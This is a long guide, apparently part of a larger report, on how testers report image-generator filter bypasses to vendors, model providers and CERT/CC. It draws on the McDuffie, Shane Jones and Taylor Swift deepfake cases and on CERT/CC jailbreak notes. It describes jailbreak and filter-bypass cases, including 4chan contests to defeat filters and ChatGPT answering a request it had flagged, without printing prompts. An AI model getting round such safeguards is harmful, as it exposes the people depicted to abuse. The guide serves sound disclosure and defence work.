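All of this assumes that the products differ only in their filters, but they may also run different models. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on Azure on 4 March 2026, about ten weeks before OpenAI removed it from its own API. OpenAI's API now offers dated versions of some models, such as the one from 8 September 2026, which makes a direct test easier to repeat. A vendor's app may not show which version it uses, so the tester should ask the vendor.

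The two image models may also have received different prompts, even though the tester typed the same request twice, because ChatGPT may rewrite a request that the vendor's tool passes on unchanged. In that case, the test still compares the two products fairly from a user's point of view, since the rewriting is part of the product, but it doesn't fairly compare the image models or the output classifiers.

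Region and language can also affect the results. Companies may apply different rules in different countries, and Microsoft may process a request to an Azure "Global" deployment in any region where the model is available. Microsoft trained and tested its main text filters in eight languages, including English, Spanish and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. If a tester uses English in ChatGPT and Polish in the vendor's product, any difference in results may be due to the language, not the company. It is best to run both tests from the same place and in the same language.

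An account with earlier violations may get stricter treatment. Two testers can check for this by each trying both products. If the results differ between testers rather than between products, the account is the more likely cause.

The date matters because companies change their defaults. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* listed a low threshold, the strictest setting, for DALL-E. By June 2026, Microsoft listed medium as the default for image generation models, but still listed low for image models in what it calls serverless deployments. Azure could therefore block a low-severity picture in 2025 and allow it in 2026 because the default or the type of deployment was different, even if no filter had become less accurate. Alternating tests between the two products on the same day removes most of the problem with dates, but only the vendor can say which type of deployment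 it uses.

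## Reporting to the model provider and the product vendor

In October 2023, Canadian artist Josh McDuffie found a prompt that made Microsoft's Image Creator draw realistic pictures of mutilated people. Versions of it produced such pictures of women and ethnic minorities, and then of celebrities and politicians. At that point he decided his experiments had gone too far and reported the prompt to Microsoft.

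The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), a column by Geoffrey Fowler, describes what happened next. Microsoft had opened its first AI bounty program three days earlier, and Image Creator was among the eligible products, so McDuffie submitted the prompt there. Two days later, Microsoft replied that the submission did not meet the company's "requirement as a security vulnerability for servicing". McDuffie resubmitted it with a different description, and Microsoft rejected it again. Fowler then submitted the prompt himself and got the same rejection email. He also filled in a Bing form for problematic Image Creator pictures, waited a week and heard nothing.

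Finally, Fowler called Microsoft's chief communications officer as a journalist. On 27 November, the company conceded that "there is more we could have done". On 5 December, it told him it had improved its safety mechanisms to block the prompt and similar ones, but a version with a few words changed still produced pictures of injured people. The call may not have caused the fix, because Microsoft could already have been working on it, but three of the four earlier reports through official channels had been rejected and the other had gone unanswered.

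Better writing would probably not have changed the bounty decisions. In its first rejection, Microsoft acknowledged that the report contained some good information, but its rules at the time excluded manipulated responses that only the attacker saw. The Bing form was the right place to report a content problem, but nobody answered the report sent there.

Fowler also tried the prompt on about half a dozen competing generators, and all but one refused it. OpenAI's own DALL-E 3 product also blocked it. The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, which summarises the column, attributes this to OpenAI's more sophisticated defences. That may be right, but Fowler does not say how many attempts he made or which filter stopped the prompt. Even so, his comparison was useful because it showed that a product built on the same model could block the request.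 The column does not mention a report to OpenAI.

### What the recipient needs to know

Triage is the recipient's first decision on whether a report is valid, how serious it is and who handles it. The person triaging may have only a few minutes and know nothing about the product's image filters, so the report has to make the finding easy to classify and reproduce.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details, so the reporter has to add them.

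Stating the access channel is especially important when reporting a bypass in an integrated generator. If McDuffie had told OpenAI only that DALL-E 3 drew mutilated people, someone there might have tried the prompt in OpenAI's own product, seen a refusal and closed the case.

The first line of the report should state the kind of finding, such as a suspected filter bypass. McDuffie wasn't sure whether bypassing an image filter counted as a security vulnerability, and the bounty form didn't make this clear. Microsoft's current portal lets the reporter select "AI derived harm". The report should then quote the policy sentence that forbids the picture and give the policy's date, because the recipient may otherwise treat the complaint as a matter of taste.

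The report also needs the date and time of the test, because a later filter update could stop the recipient from reproducing the result. It should also give the number of attempts and the bypass rate. If the true bypass rate is 35%, someone who tries the prompt once has a 65% chance of seeing no forbidden picture and may conclude that the report is wrong. Ten attempts reduce that chance to about 1%. If the rate is 15%, ten attempts still leave a 20% chance of seeing nothing, so the reporter should suggest how many attempts to make.

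The report should include results from other products, even negative ones, and describe the likely harm, including who is affected and whether anyone has already misused the weakness. Microsoft twice told Fowler that people were using its AI in ways the company had not intended. That response puts the responsibility on the user, but the politicians in the pictures had not used Image Creator. Some researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, because a problem that looks minor in one case can be severe at scale.

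A proposed fix helps the recipient decide which team should get the report. It also helps under OpenAI's safety bounty, which may make an exception for a harmful flaw with discrete steps to fix it. But outsiders usually can't see which filter failed, so the reporter should label the suspected cause as a guess. "Please check whether the output classifier runs on edited pictures" is more useful than a confident but wrong diagnosis.

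Recipients also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the reporter has published the finding or is about to, because this affects how urgently they have to act. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, asked for this. The reporter should also list every other organisation that has the report and ask for a case number, which the companies can use to refer to the same finding when they talk to each other.

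All this can still fit in a one-page summary, with the full log available on request. The surveyed forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields because, according to the consultations, reporters want to finish quickly while recipients want details.

### A model report

The example below uses results from the constructed test in which the tester asked a chat app and a design tool for an image of a bloody battle between invented soldiers. The companies, dates and figures are invented.

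| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Suspected filter bypass: the design tool shows realistic gore that its policy forbids. No unauthorised access involved. |
| Recipients | Larkspur (product vendor) and Northgate (model provider), both on 3 March |
| Product | Larkspur Sketch, web version, "new image" feature, used in English from Ireland |
| Model | Northgate Image 3, according to the product's help page. Exact version unknown. |
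| Test date | 2 March, 10:00 to 12:30 UTC |
| Policy | Larkspur content rules of 1 February: "Do not create realistic images of severe injury." |
| Attempts | 20 requests, one image each: 3 refused, 9 withheld, 1 harmless image, 7 forbidden images |
| Bypass rate | 35% (95% interval: 18% to 57%). Please make at least 10 attempts to reproduce it. |
| Harmless control | Museum poster about the same battle: 1 of 20 refused |
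| Other products | Northgate's chat app, same request and day: 0 forbidden images in 20 attempts (95% interval: 0% to 16%) |
| Likely harm | Users, including children, could make and share realistic gore. Similar requests might work for real people, which I have not tested. I know of no misuse. |
| Suspected cause | Weaker text filtering in Larkspur Sketch. Northgate's output classifier may also miss some of these images. Both are guesses. |
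| Proposed remedy | Larkspur: check the full meaning of the request before generation. Northgate: run the output classifier on the 7 images. |
| Evidence | Request times for all attempts are in the attached log. The prompt and one image are available through an encrypted channel. |
| Publication | Nothing public so far. I plan to publish a summary without the prompt on 17 April. |
| Reply requested | A case number and a named contact by 5 March, and by 10 March whether you can reproduce the finding |

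The entry on likely harm separates what the tester observed from what the tester suspects.

### Sending the prompt and the images

A working prompt needs more protection than most descriptions of software flaws because anyone who gets it can paste it into the product, while turning a description of a flaw into an attack may take considerable skill. The reporter should therefore keep the prompt out of the title, the summary and any ordinary email, since people tend to forward these.

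It is safer to send the summary first and ask who should receive the prompt. The reporter can then upload the prompt as a separate file through the company's reporting portal. If there is no portal, the reporter can send an encrypted file and share the password another way, such as by phone. Some organisations publish a PGP key, which lets anyone encrypt a message so that only the key's owner can read it. CERT/CC offers one on its website. A public link to the test chat is a poor substitute, since anyone who gets the link may be able to open the chat.

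The recipient may not need the images if the report includes a session or request identifier from the product, because the company can use it to look up the attempt in its own records. When the generator is built into another company's product, the identifier may help only one of the two companies. For example, OpenAI cannot see the prompts that customers send to its models on Azure, so it could not use an identifier from an Azure-based design tool to find the request and would need the prompt or a sample image.

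One image is normally enough to show what got past the filter. The file name should be neutral, and the message should describe the content so the recipient can decide who opens it and when. Security researchers asked Longpre and colleagues for a description field next to each uploaded file, which would serve the same purpose.

Reporters should never attach illegal material, even as proof. Sending a company a sexual image of a child distributes the image and puts the company in possession of it. Longpre and colleagues describe these as strict-liability cases, in which possessing or submitting the evidence may be an offence even if the reporter meant well. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on such cases.

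The child safety organisations that were consulted recommended making two separate reports. The detailed one goes to an official body, such as the Internet Watch Foundation or its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which should tell the reporter what to send and how. The other can go to the company and leaves out the image and the prompt. It might contain only the product, the model, the time and the category of content that the filter failed to block. Some experts wanted to remove free-text boxes from such reports, because a detailed description could itself count as illegal content.

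A report should also describe a fake intimate image of a real adult in words rather than attach it, whatever the local law. Attaching the image would show it to more strangers, and the people handling the report can understand the failure without seeing it.

### Vendor first, provider first or both

Telling Microsoft first made sense in McDuffie's case because Microsoft ran the product and OpenAI's own product blocked the prompt. A product vendor can also inspect its logs, tighten its settings or switch off a feature, which the model provider may be unable to do. The risk is that the vendor repairs its text filter and never tells the provider about a weak output classifier.

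If the provider's own product fails in the same way, it makes more sense to start with the provider. This may also be the only practical choice if the vendor has no suitable channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) classified 264 AI vendors by their disclosure policies. Only 46 (17%) clearly encouraged reports of AI vulnerabilities, and some of the 46 accepted such reports only through a separate channel without rewards. A vendor may also redirect a report to the provider. Microsoft at first told one of its own engineers to take his findings about harmful images to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024).

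For most integrated generators, it is best to tell both companies on the same day. An outsider can rarely rule out a fault at either one, and reporting to one after the other could add weeks if the first decides the problem belongs to the second. Each report should name the other company and give that company's case number once it exists.

When two companies receive a report, each can also wait for the other to act. To prevent this, the reporter can ask each company a question that only it can answer. In the model report, the reporter could ask Larkspur which filter settings the "new image" feature uses, and ask Northgate whether its output classifier flags the seven pictures.

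Reporting to both companies exposes the prompt to more people, and the rules for the two reports may conflict. For example, a bounty's terms might forbid the reporter to share the finding with anyone else, including the other company. The reporter should read the terms before submitting, and either get written consent to inform the other company or use an ordinary reporting channel without that restriction.

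A separate cloud host, if there is one, is a third possible recipient. The product vendor is the host's customer, so it can usually raise the problem with the host more effectively than a stranger can. But if the reporter knows that the host runs the filter that failed, it makes sense to send the host the same summary.

### Warning other companies that use the model

A weakness in a shared model or classifier can affect products that the reporter has never heard of. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that a reporter may find a problem in one system without looking across all the companies that might share it.

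The model provider should normally warn the other vendors, because it knows which companies buy access to its model, or at least which cloud hosts resell it. Those hosts can then warn their own customers. The product vendor should tell the provider what it has found, including any sign that the fault lies in a shared part.

It is unclear whether providers reliably warn their customers about reported flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A provider has more reason to warn its customers than its competitors, since a scandal involving a customer's product may also hurt the provider. But it may hesitate to tell paying customers that its classifier is weak.

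*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordination centre label each report and forward it to organisations that subscribe to that label. A company that builds on OpenAI's gpt-image-2 could subscribe to that name and hear about relevant failures without depending on OpenAI to pass them on. Warnings about filter bypasses should leave out the prompt. A vendor can check its settings knowing only that a classifier misses a certain kind of violence, and sending the working prompt to 50 companies would make a leak much more likely.

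### What CERT/CC can do

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) contacts the affected companies, passes information between them and can publish the result as a vulnerability note. Reporters and companies work on cases in VINCE, a shared online system where notified companies can review the report. CERT/CC usually wants reporters to contact the affected company first, and it typically responds to requests for help within 24 to 48 hours. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* offers help with cases that go wrong, such as when only some of the affected companies respond.

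CERT/CC has handled AI safeguard cases before, though the two below concern text, not images. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes the first. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published its note on 30 January 2025, by which time OpenAI had mitigated the problem. When CERT/CC reproduced the failure, ChatGPT removed the request for violating its usage policies and then answered it anyway, several times in a row. A company can act on this kind of detail because it shows that one part of the system detected the violation but did not stop the answer.

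The second case involved many more companies and went less smoothly. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists these notifications before publication on 25 April 2025:

| Company | Notified | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

DeepSeek is the only company with a statement in the note's list. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The list may not include every reply, because the note says elsewhere that various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services.

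The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified. CERT/CC or OpenAI may have told Microsoft in some other way, but a coordinator can contact the model provider and miss a company that builds on its models. Someone reporting a bypass in an integrated generator should therefore list every affected product in the request and ask the coordinator which companies it has contacted.

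A reporter also can't count on CERT/CC to take an image-filter case. CERT/CC has limited staff and may decline even a good report. It sets priorities partly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates impact by the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, and a gory picture harms none of these. CERT/CC took its second case even though it described the jailbreaks as low severity on their own. But a case about a weakness shared by several companies is probably easier to justify taking than one about a bypass in a single design tool.

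Since 2026, reporters have also been able to reach CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after their survey. It turns one form into a standard report that the reporter can send to several companies, coordinators and incident databases. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The reporter can also download the report without sending it. If the form indicates child sexual abuse material, the system blocks the normal submission and shows where to report it instead.

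Reports that a user sends to CERT/CC this way arrive in VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, its specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. This could reduce the risk that a report fails to reach a company like Microsoft. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to faster repairs, and Microsoft was neither in their survey nor among the developers they consulted. Until Microsoft confirms that it accepts these reports, anyone reporting a problem in Copilot should also use Microsoft's portal.

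### How long to wait before publishing

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and publishing it after the companies have had time to act. With a deadline, the companies have a reason to hurry and the reporter knows how long to wait before publishing.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets the deadline for publishing a flaw at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an established standard. It regards 45 days as difficult for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. In the ChatGPT case, it published exactly 45 days after notifying OpenAI.

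Some security firms are stricter with companies that don't reply. RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy* allows 14 days for a first response, which the firm can extend to 45 if the company gives good reasons. The firm explains that 95% of companies that had not replied within 14 days never replied. That is one firm's experience with software flaws, but Fowler's unanswered form suggests that a reporter should set an early deadline for the first reply and a later date for publication.

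These deadlines suit software that a company has to repair, test and distribute before its users install the new version. An image filter differs in several ways:

| | Flaw in installed software | Bypass of an image filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The company, then every user | The company |
| Fastest first repair | Often days or weeks | Sometimes hours, because the filter runs on the company's server |
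| Risk after the repair | Users who have not updated | The same kind of picture under a new wording |
| What users can do after publication | Install the update or stop using the feature | Very little, apart from avoiding the product |

A single 45-day deadline is too long for a first response and may be too short for a lasting repair. A company that can block a prompt within hours should not let the prompt keep working for six weeks, particularly if it produces sexual images of real people. But if a reporter demands a complete repair within a week, the company may only add words to a blocklist.

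A reasonable compromise is a schedule with three dates. The company confirms receipt within two working days. Within a week, it either puts a temporary block in place or explains why it can't. After 45 days, the reporter publishes a summary, unless the company shows that it is making progress on a more thorough fix and needs more time. No standard prescribes this schedule, and a bypass that produces only mild images in a little-used product would justify a slower one.

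If other people are already using the bypass, the first two dates should be earlier. McDuffie showed Fowler pictures on social media that appeared to have been made by exploiting similar weaknesses, so Microsoft had reason to act at once. That doesn't mean he should have published the prompt. Publishing a software flaw can help users protect themselves, but publishing the wording of a bypass mainly helps people who want to make the pictures.

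A public summary can still be useful without the prompt. Parents and schools can use it to decide whether to allow the product, other companies can check their own filters, and people who appear in fake pictures can learn where the pictures came from. These readers need to know which product failed, when, how often and with what kind of picture. CERT/CC advises people who publish on their own to explain the issue without including a full proof of concept that others could misuse. For a filter bypass, even a careful description of the method may be enough for someone to recreate the prompt, so the summary should describe the result and leave out the method.

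Before publishing, the reporter should send both companies the draft and ask them to correct factual errors by a fixed date. The reporter should also give both companies the same publication date from the start. In a CERT/CC case involving several companies, X had 17 days' notice while OpenAI had 50. If the reporter contacts a product vendor late, it may be fairer to postpone publication than to give the company that runs the failing product the least time to fix it.

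## When a report is dismissed or unanswered

In late 2023 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, was testing DALL-E 3 on his own initiative when he found what he believed was a way past some of its filters. He told his managers on 1 December. They asked him to also report it in Microsoft's internal system for security incidents, and the company closed the case the same day.

GeekWire, a technology news site, published the message closing Jones's report. The sender explained that the team monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cyber threats, that the report did not seem to affect either, and that Jones should submit feedback on OpenAI's website. The sender was probably right about the network, since a violent picture doesn't threaten it. But Microsoft was running its own image generators on DALL-E 3, and the sender didn't direct Jones to anyone who worked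 on them.

Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on Saturday 9 December and got no reply. On Thursday 14 December he published an open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn, asking the board to suspend DALL-E 3 in OpenAI's products and its API. Without describing the technique, he wrote that it could produce disturbing, violent images and still worked that morning.

He then told his managers about the letter, and his own manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the post immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted it. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, a collection of his letters, Jones (2024) writes that he asked for the reasons repeatedly but never received them.

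On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two US senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He met Senate committee staff in February. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

### Two accounts of one technique

The table sets Jones's account beside the companies' statements of January and March 2024, which GeekWire and TechTarget's *Microsoft whistleblower, OpenAI, the NYT, and ethical AI* reported:

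| Subject | Jones | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| The technique | It got past some of the filters and still worked on 14 December | Microsoft: it did not bypass the filters in any of its image products. OpenAI: it does not bypass its safety systems |
| Internal reporting | He used the internal system, and Microsoft closed the case | Microsoft: it had recommended internal channels so that it could test his concerns before he went public |
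| The report to OpenAI | He got no reply to his submission of 9 December | OpenAI: it investigated as soon as it received the report |
| Contact with Microsoft | By 5 pm on 30 January, nobody had contacted him to discuss his concerns | Microsoft, in March: it had arranged meetings with product leaders and responsible-AI staff |
| The deleted post | The legal department demanded its removal | Microsoft's statements give no reason for the demand |

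The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The meetings, for example, probably took place after 30 January. Even the disagreement about the technique has several possible explanations in which both sides are roughly right.

Jones claimed only that he had bypassed some of the safeguards. Suppose his technique got a violent request past a text filter, and the output classifier then allowed the picture because it was disturbing but not graphic enough to block. Jones would have seen a filter fail, even though the companies thought the system had correctly allowed the picture. Their disagreement would then have been about whether a policy forbade the picture, which is the first question in the test for a filter bypass.

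The dates may also matter, because neither company said when it tested the technique. If OpenAI updated a filter after 14 December and tested the technique in January, Jones and OpenAI could both have been right at the time. OpenAI's use of the present tense fits this explanation. Microsoft's statement that the technique "did not" bypass its filters fits less well, though it may describe only what its testers saw.

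The companies may also have missed the technique by chance, because a short test can easily miss one that works only occasionally. Neither said how many attempts it made.

Finally, Jones's December letter was about OpenAI's deployment of DALL-E 3, while Microsoft's denial was about Microsoft's products. Microsoft's statement would be true if the technique worked only in OpenAI's products, but that would not explain OpenAI's denial.

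One side may simply be wrong. Jones may have mistaken permitted pictures for forbidden ones, or the companies may have tested the technique carelessly. Outsiders cannot tell, because they have neither his prompt and pictures nor the companies' test records. Jones gave documents to the Senate committee staff and offered the same material to Microsoft's board, so better evidence exists, but only someone with access to both sides' records could settle the matter.

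It is also unclear what prompted OpenAI's investigation. Microsoft said that one of its senior product leaders had passed on Jones's feedback, so OpenAI may have acted on that without connecting it to the web submission. A short reply giving the test date, the product and the number of attempts would have let Jones point out a mistake in the test or accept that there was none. He told GeekWire that OpenAI's silence led him to write the public letter.

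### Pictures that nobody asked for

By March, Jones's main complaint had changed. He had sent Microsoft's board a link to more than 200 worrying pictures from Copilot Designer, many of them unrelated to his December technique. In one example, a two-word prompt that mentioned neither people nor sex returned a woman in her underwear. According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, the tool also tended to draw demons and monsters in response to text about abortion rights.

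The companies' January denials do not address these unsolicited harmful outputs. Even if a technique fails to get past a filter, the generator may still draw harmful images for someone who uses no technique.

The evidence for this second complaint is much stronger, partly because OpenAI had already disclosed the problem in early versions of DALL-E 3. AIWI reports that the news channel CNBC reproduced pictures like those Jones described. Mark Beccue, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, was more doubtful because nobody else seemed to be reporting the problem, while many people had complained about historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini. But a user who gets one odd picture may just try again instead of reporting it.

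The 200 pictures don't show how often the problem occurred, because Jones did not say in his letters how many requests he made to get them. OpenAI's 0.7% figure for racy pictures at launch may not apply to Microsoft's product. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

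He also objected to realistic pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, although the request had asked for armed teenagers. Whether that was a bypass, a missing filter or permitted content depends on Microsoft's policy at the time. In the same internal post, from February, he wrote that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood. This somewhat supports Microsoft's view of its filters for violent images, but he wrote the post more than two months after his first report, and the filters could have changed in between.

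Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". This smaller request was a good one because it didn't require retraining a model or agreeing about the December technique, and OpenAI had already published the weakness that parents would be warned about. By Jones's account, Microsoft did neither and kept advertising the product for "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

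Jones also told the board why he thought such reports didn't reach the right people. Employees could write to the Office of Responsible AI, but their messages went to five people, and Jones received no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product team. If that is accurate, a report could reach a responsible-AI specialist at Microsoft without reaching anyone who could change the filter.

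Microsoft gave TechTarget a more favourable description, saying that it had dedicated red teams, that Jones was not on them, and that it had encouraged him to create an anonymous ID so the product team could look up his prompts and try to reproduce the results. Suggesting the ID was sensible, but it would have been more useful in December, when Jones could still have supplied fresh examples of the disputed technique.

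### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, made without her consent, spread across social media. One account's posts on X drew more than 27 million views in 19 hours before X suspended the account, according to NBC New York. A few days later, Jones told lawmakers that this was the type of abuse he had been concerned about.

The technology news site 404 Media made the link to Microsoft. Its first report, quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, traced the images to a group on the messaging app Telegram and said the group used a free Microsoft image generator as at least one of its tools. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them further back, to the message board 4chan. Its researchers found a thread that encouraged people to get past the filters of DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image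 Creator, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). The first explicit AI image of Swift appeared there on 6 January, 11 days before the images reportedly reached Telegram and 12 days before they appeared on X.

According to CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, OpenAI said nobody had made the images with ChatGPT or its API. Someone could still have made them with DALL-E 3 in a Microsoft product. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had so far found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content. The company strengthened its text filtering as a precaution, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. 404 Media then confirmed that workarounds people had discussed for Designer no longer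 worked.

That is good evidence that people were using Designer to make sexual images of celebrities, and reasonable evidence that its text filter had a gap. It is weaker evidence that the images that went viral were made through that gap. 404 Media's headline, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, says they were, but the article's opening says only that they came from places where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities. Those people may also have used other tools.

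The images are even weaker evidence for Jones's December report. His open letter mentioned violent images but not sexual images of real people, and nothing public connects his technique with those used on 4chan. The first image of Swift in the thread appeared 36 days after he reported to Microsoft, so the company had time to fix the weakness he found, but fixing it might not have prevented the abuse. The episode does support his more general warning that determined users could get past the filters in Microsoft's products.

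Before Jones's warning, Microsoft already had reason to know that people were trying to misuse Bing Image Creator. On 6 October 2023, Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) described 4chan users making antisemitic propaganda with it. Media Matters, an American group that monitors right-wing media, later counted more than 300 cases of users linking to the generator on one 4chan board, despite warnings to both companies in early October. The count covers links, not successful bypasses.

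### What became of the case

Microsoft did not withdraw Copilot Designer. A few days after the March letters, it blocked some of the terms Jones had complained about, according to Neowin. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. AIWI found no public information on whether the agency or Microsoft's board had acted on any of his requests.

Jones still worked at Microsoft when AIWI wrote its account. OpenAI had met him to discuss his concerns, and later thanked him publicly for reporting another problem, in which GPT-4 forwarded image requests that it would normally have refused. Jones said that OpenAI valued independent researchers and had taken his feedback into account. These exchanges suggest that OpenAI came to regard him as a useful tester, but they don't settle who was right about the December technique.

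### Taking a report further

A company may close a case without rejecting the finding. Before escalating, the reporter should ask which product the company tested, when, and how many times. If the company closed the report as the wrong type, as Microsoft did with Jones's, the reporter can resubmit it through the channel for content problems.

If that fails, the best recipient depends on what went wrong:

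| Recipient | When it makes sense | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The other company in the chain | The first company says that the fault lies elsewhere | It may say the same |
| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Several products share the weakness, or a company denies a finding that others can reproduce | It may decline the case |
| Senior executives or the board | The reporting process itself has failed | They have to rely on the company's own experts |
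| A regulator | The company may be misleading consumers or breaking the law | It may never tell the reporter what it did |
| A journalist | Serious harm is continuing and the companies do not respond | The reporter loses control over what appears |

Jones's March letters fit this table quite well. He asked Microsoft's board to investigate the company's legal department and reporting process, and he asked the FTC to help inform parents and teachers about risks that Microsoft did not disclose. The FTC could consider that request without reproducing a bypass.

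Jones's December letter is harder to defend in full. He had good reason to contact someone more senior, because OpenAI had not confirmed receipt within the two working days suggested earlier for image filters. But he went public five days after his submission, which gave OpenAI only three full working days, and he asked the board to suspend the entire model. A private letter asking the board to confirm by a set date whether the technique worked would have been harder to ignore or dismiss. Because he asked for DALL-E 3 to be shut down, the companies could answer the claim about one technique without addressing the broader criticism.

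Waiting also has risks. If Jones had waited 45 days from his submission to OpenAI, the letter would have appeared on 23 January, one day before the posts about Swift went viral. When people are already sharing ways to abuse a product, a reporter should shorten the deadlines and say so in the first message. The journalists who contacted Microsoft in these cases saw changes within days or weeks, much sooner than most people who used the official forms could expect.

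But famous victims get more press attention. Swift's fans flooded X with other pictures of her, and the White House commented on the case, though Graphika found that she was not the 4chan community's most frequent target. A report about an unknown woman may get no such response, and publicity could easily bring her more abuse. The person making the report therefore needs her consent before giving a journalist her name or any other identifying detail.

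### Warning the public without helping imitators

The strongest reason to publish a weakness is that the people most likely to misuse it may already know about it. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* describes weeks of daily competitions on 4chan to find words that would get past image filters. Staying quiet about such a weakness mostly prevents parents, schools and the people in the pictures from learning about it.

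Those competitions are also the best argument for caution, because their participants would probably be among the first to try any working prompt a researcher published. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, told The New York Times that the participants were motivated by the challenge and treated new restrictions as another obstacle to defeat. Users who posted successful images received compliments and requests for the prompts.

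Such people can learn where to look even from a warning that omits the prompt. That risk is real for an obscure product, but it was small for Microsoft Designer because posters in the 4chan thread had already named it as a target.

The public summary of a bypass should still describe the result and leave out the method, as Jones's open letter did. His internal post from February quoted several requests in full, and it became public as an attachment to his letter to the board. There is a fair case for quoting a request in full when the harmful output was unsolicited, because the wording is the evidence that the user asked for nothing harmful. Quoting the request for armed teenagers was less useful, and he could have described it instead.

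When Jones left out the prompt, the companies could deny his claim and no reader could check it. A reporter can reduce this problem by having a trusted person repeat the test before publication and state the result publicly, much as Fowler did with McDuffie's prompt. That person has to keep the same records and follow the same legal limits as the original tester.

A reporter can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Nobody can realistically work out a long report from its hash. If the reporter later shows the file to an investigator, a matching hash proves that the file existed when the hash was published and has not changed since, but not that the technique worked. Hashing only the prompt would be riskier, because someone could guess short prompts until one matched.

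If a company disputes the finding before publication, the public summary should include its denial and any test details it gives. If it gives none, the reporter can say so, as in "Microsoft said that it could not reproduce this but did not say how often it tried." This wording is fair to the company and helps readers judge the denial.

### Employees who report their own company

An outside tester who goes public mainly risks losing an account or facing a legal claim. An employee also risks losing their job, and may have signed a confidentiality agreement that covers the evidence needed to support the warning. Jones kept his job, and told GeekWire that he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if necessary. AIWI knows of no legal support he received.

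American whistleblower law might not have helped him much. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the AI risks that worry employees are not yet illegal. A generated image of a gory battle, for example, may violate the company's policy without breaking any law, so these laws may not protect an employee who reports it. A complaint that a company misleads parents about a product's risks may come closer to reporting a legal violation, depending on the facts.

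Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind raised the same problem in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage, but someone whose complaint attracts less coverage can't rely on a company doing the same.

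Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said her departure was unrelated to them and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued over his dismissal. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that xAI fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot Grok, shortly before he was due to present them to its leadership. These claims are disputed, and they mainly show that a case can depend heavily on a manager's reasons, which the employee rarely has in writing.

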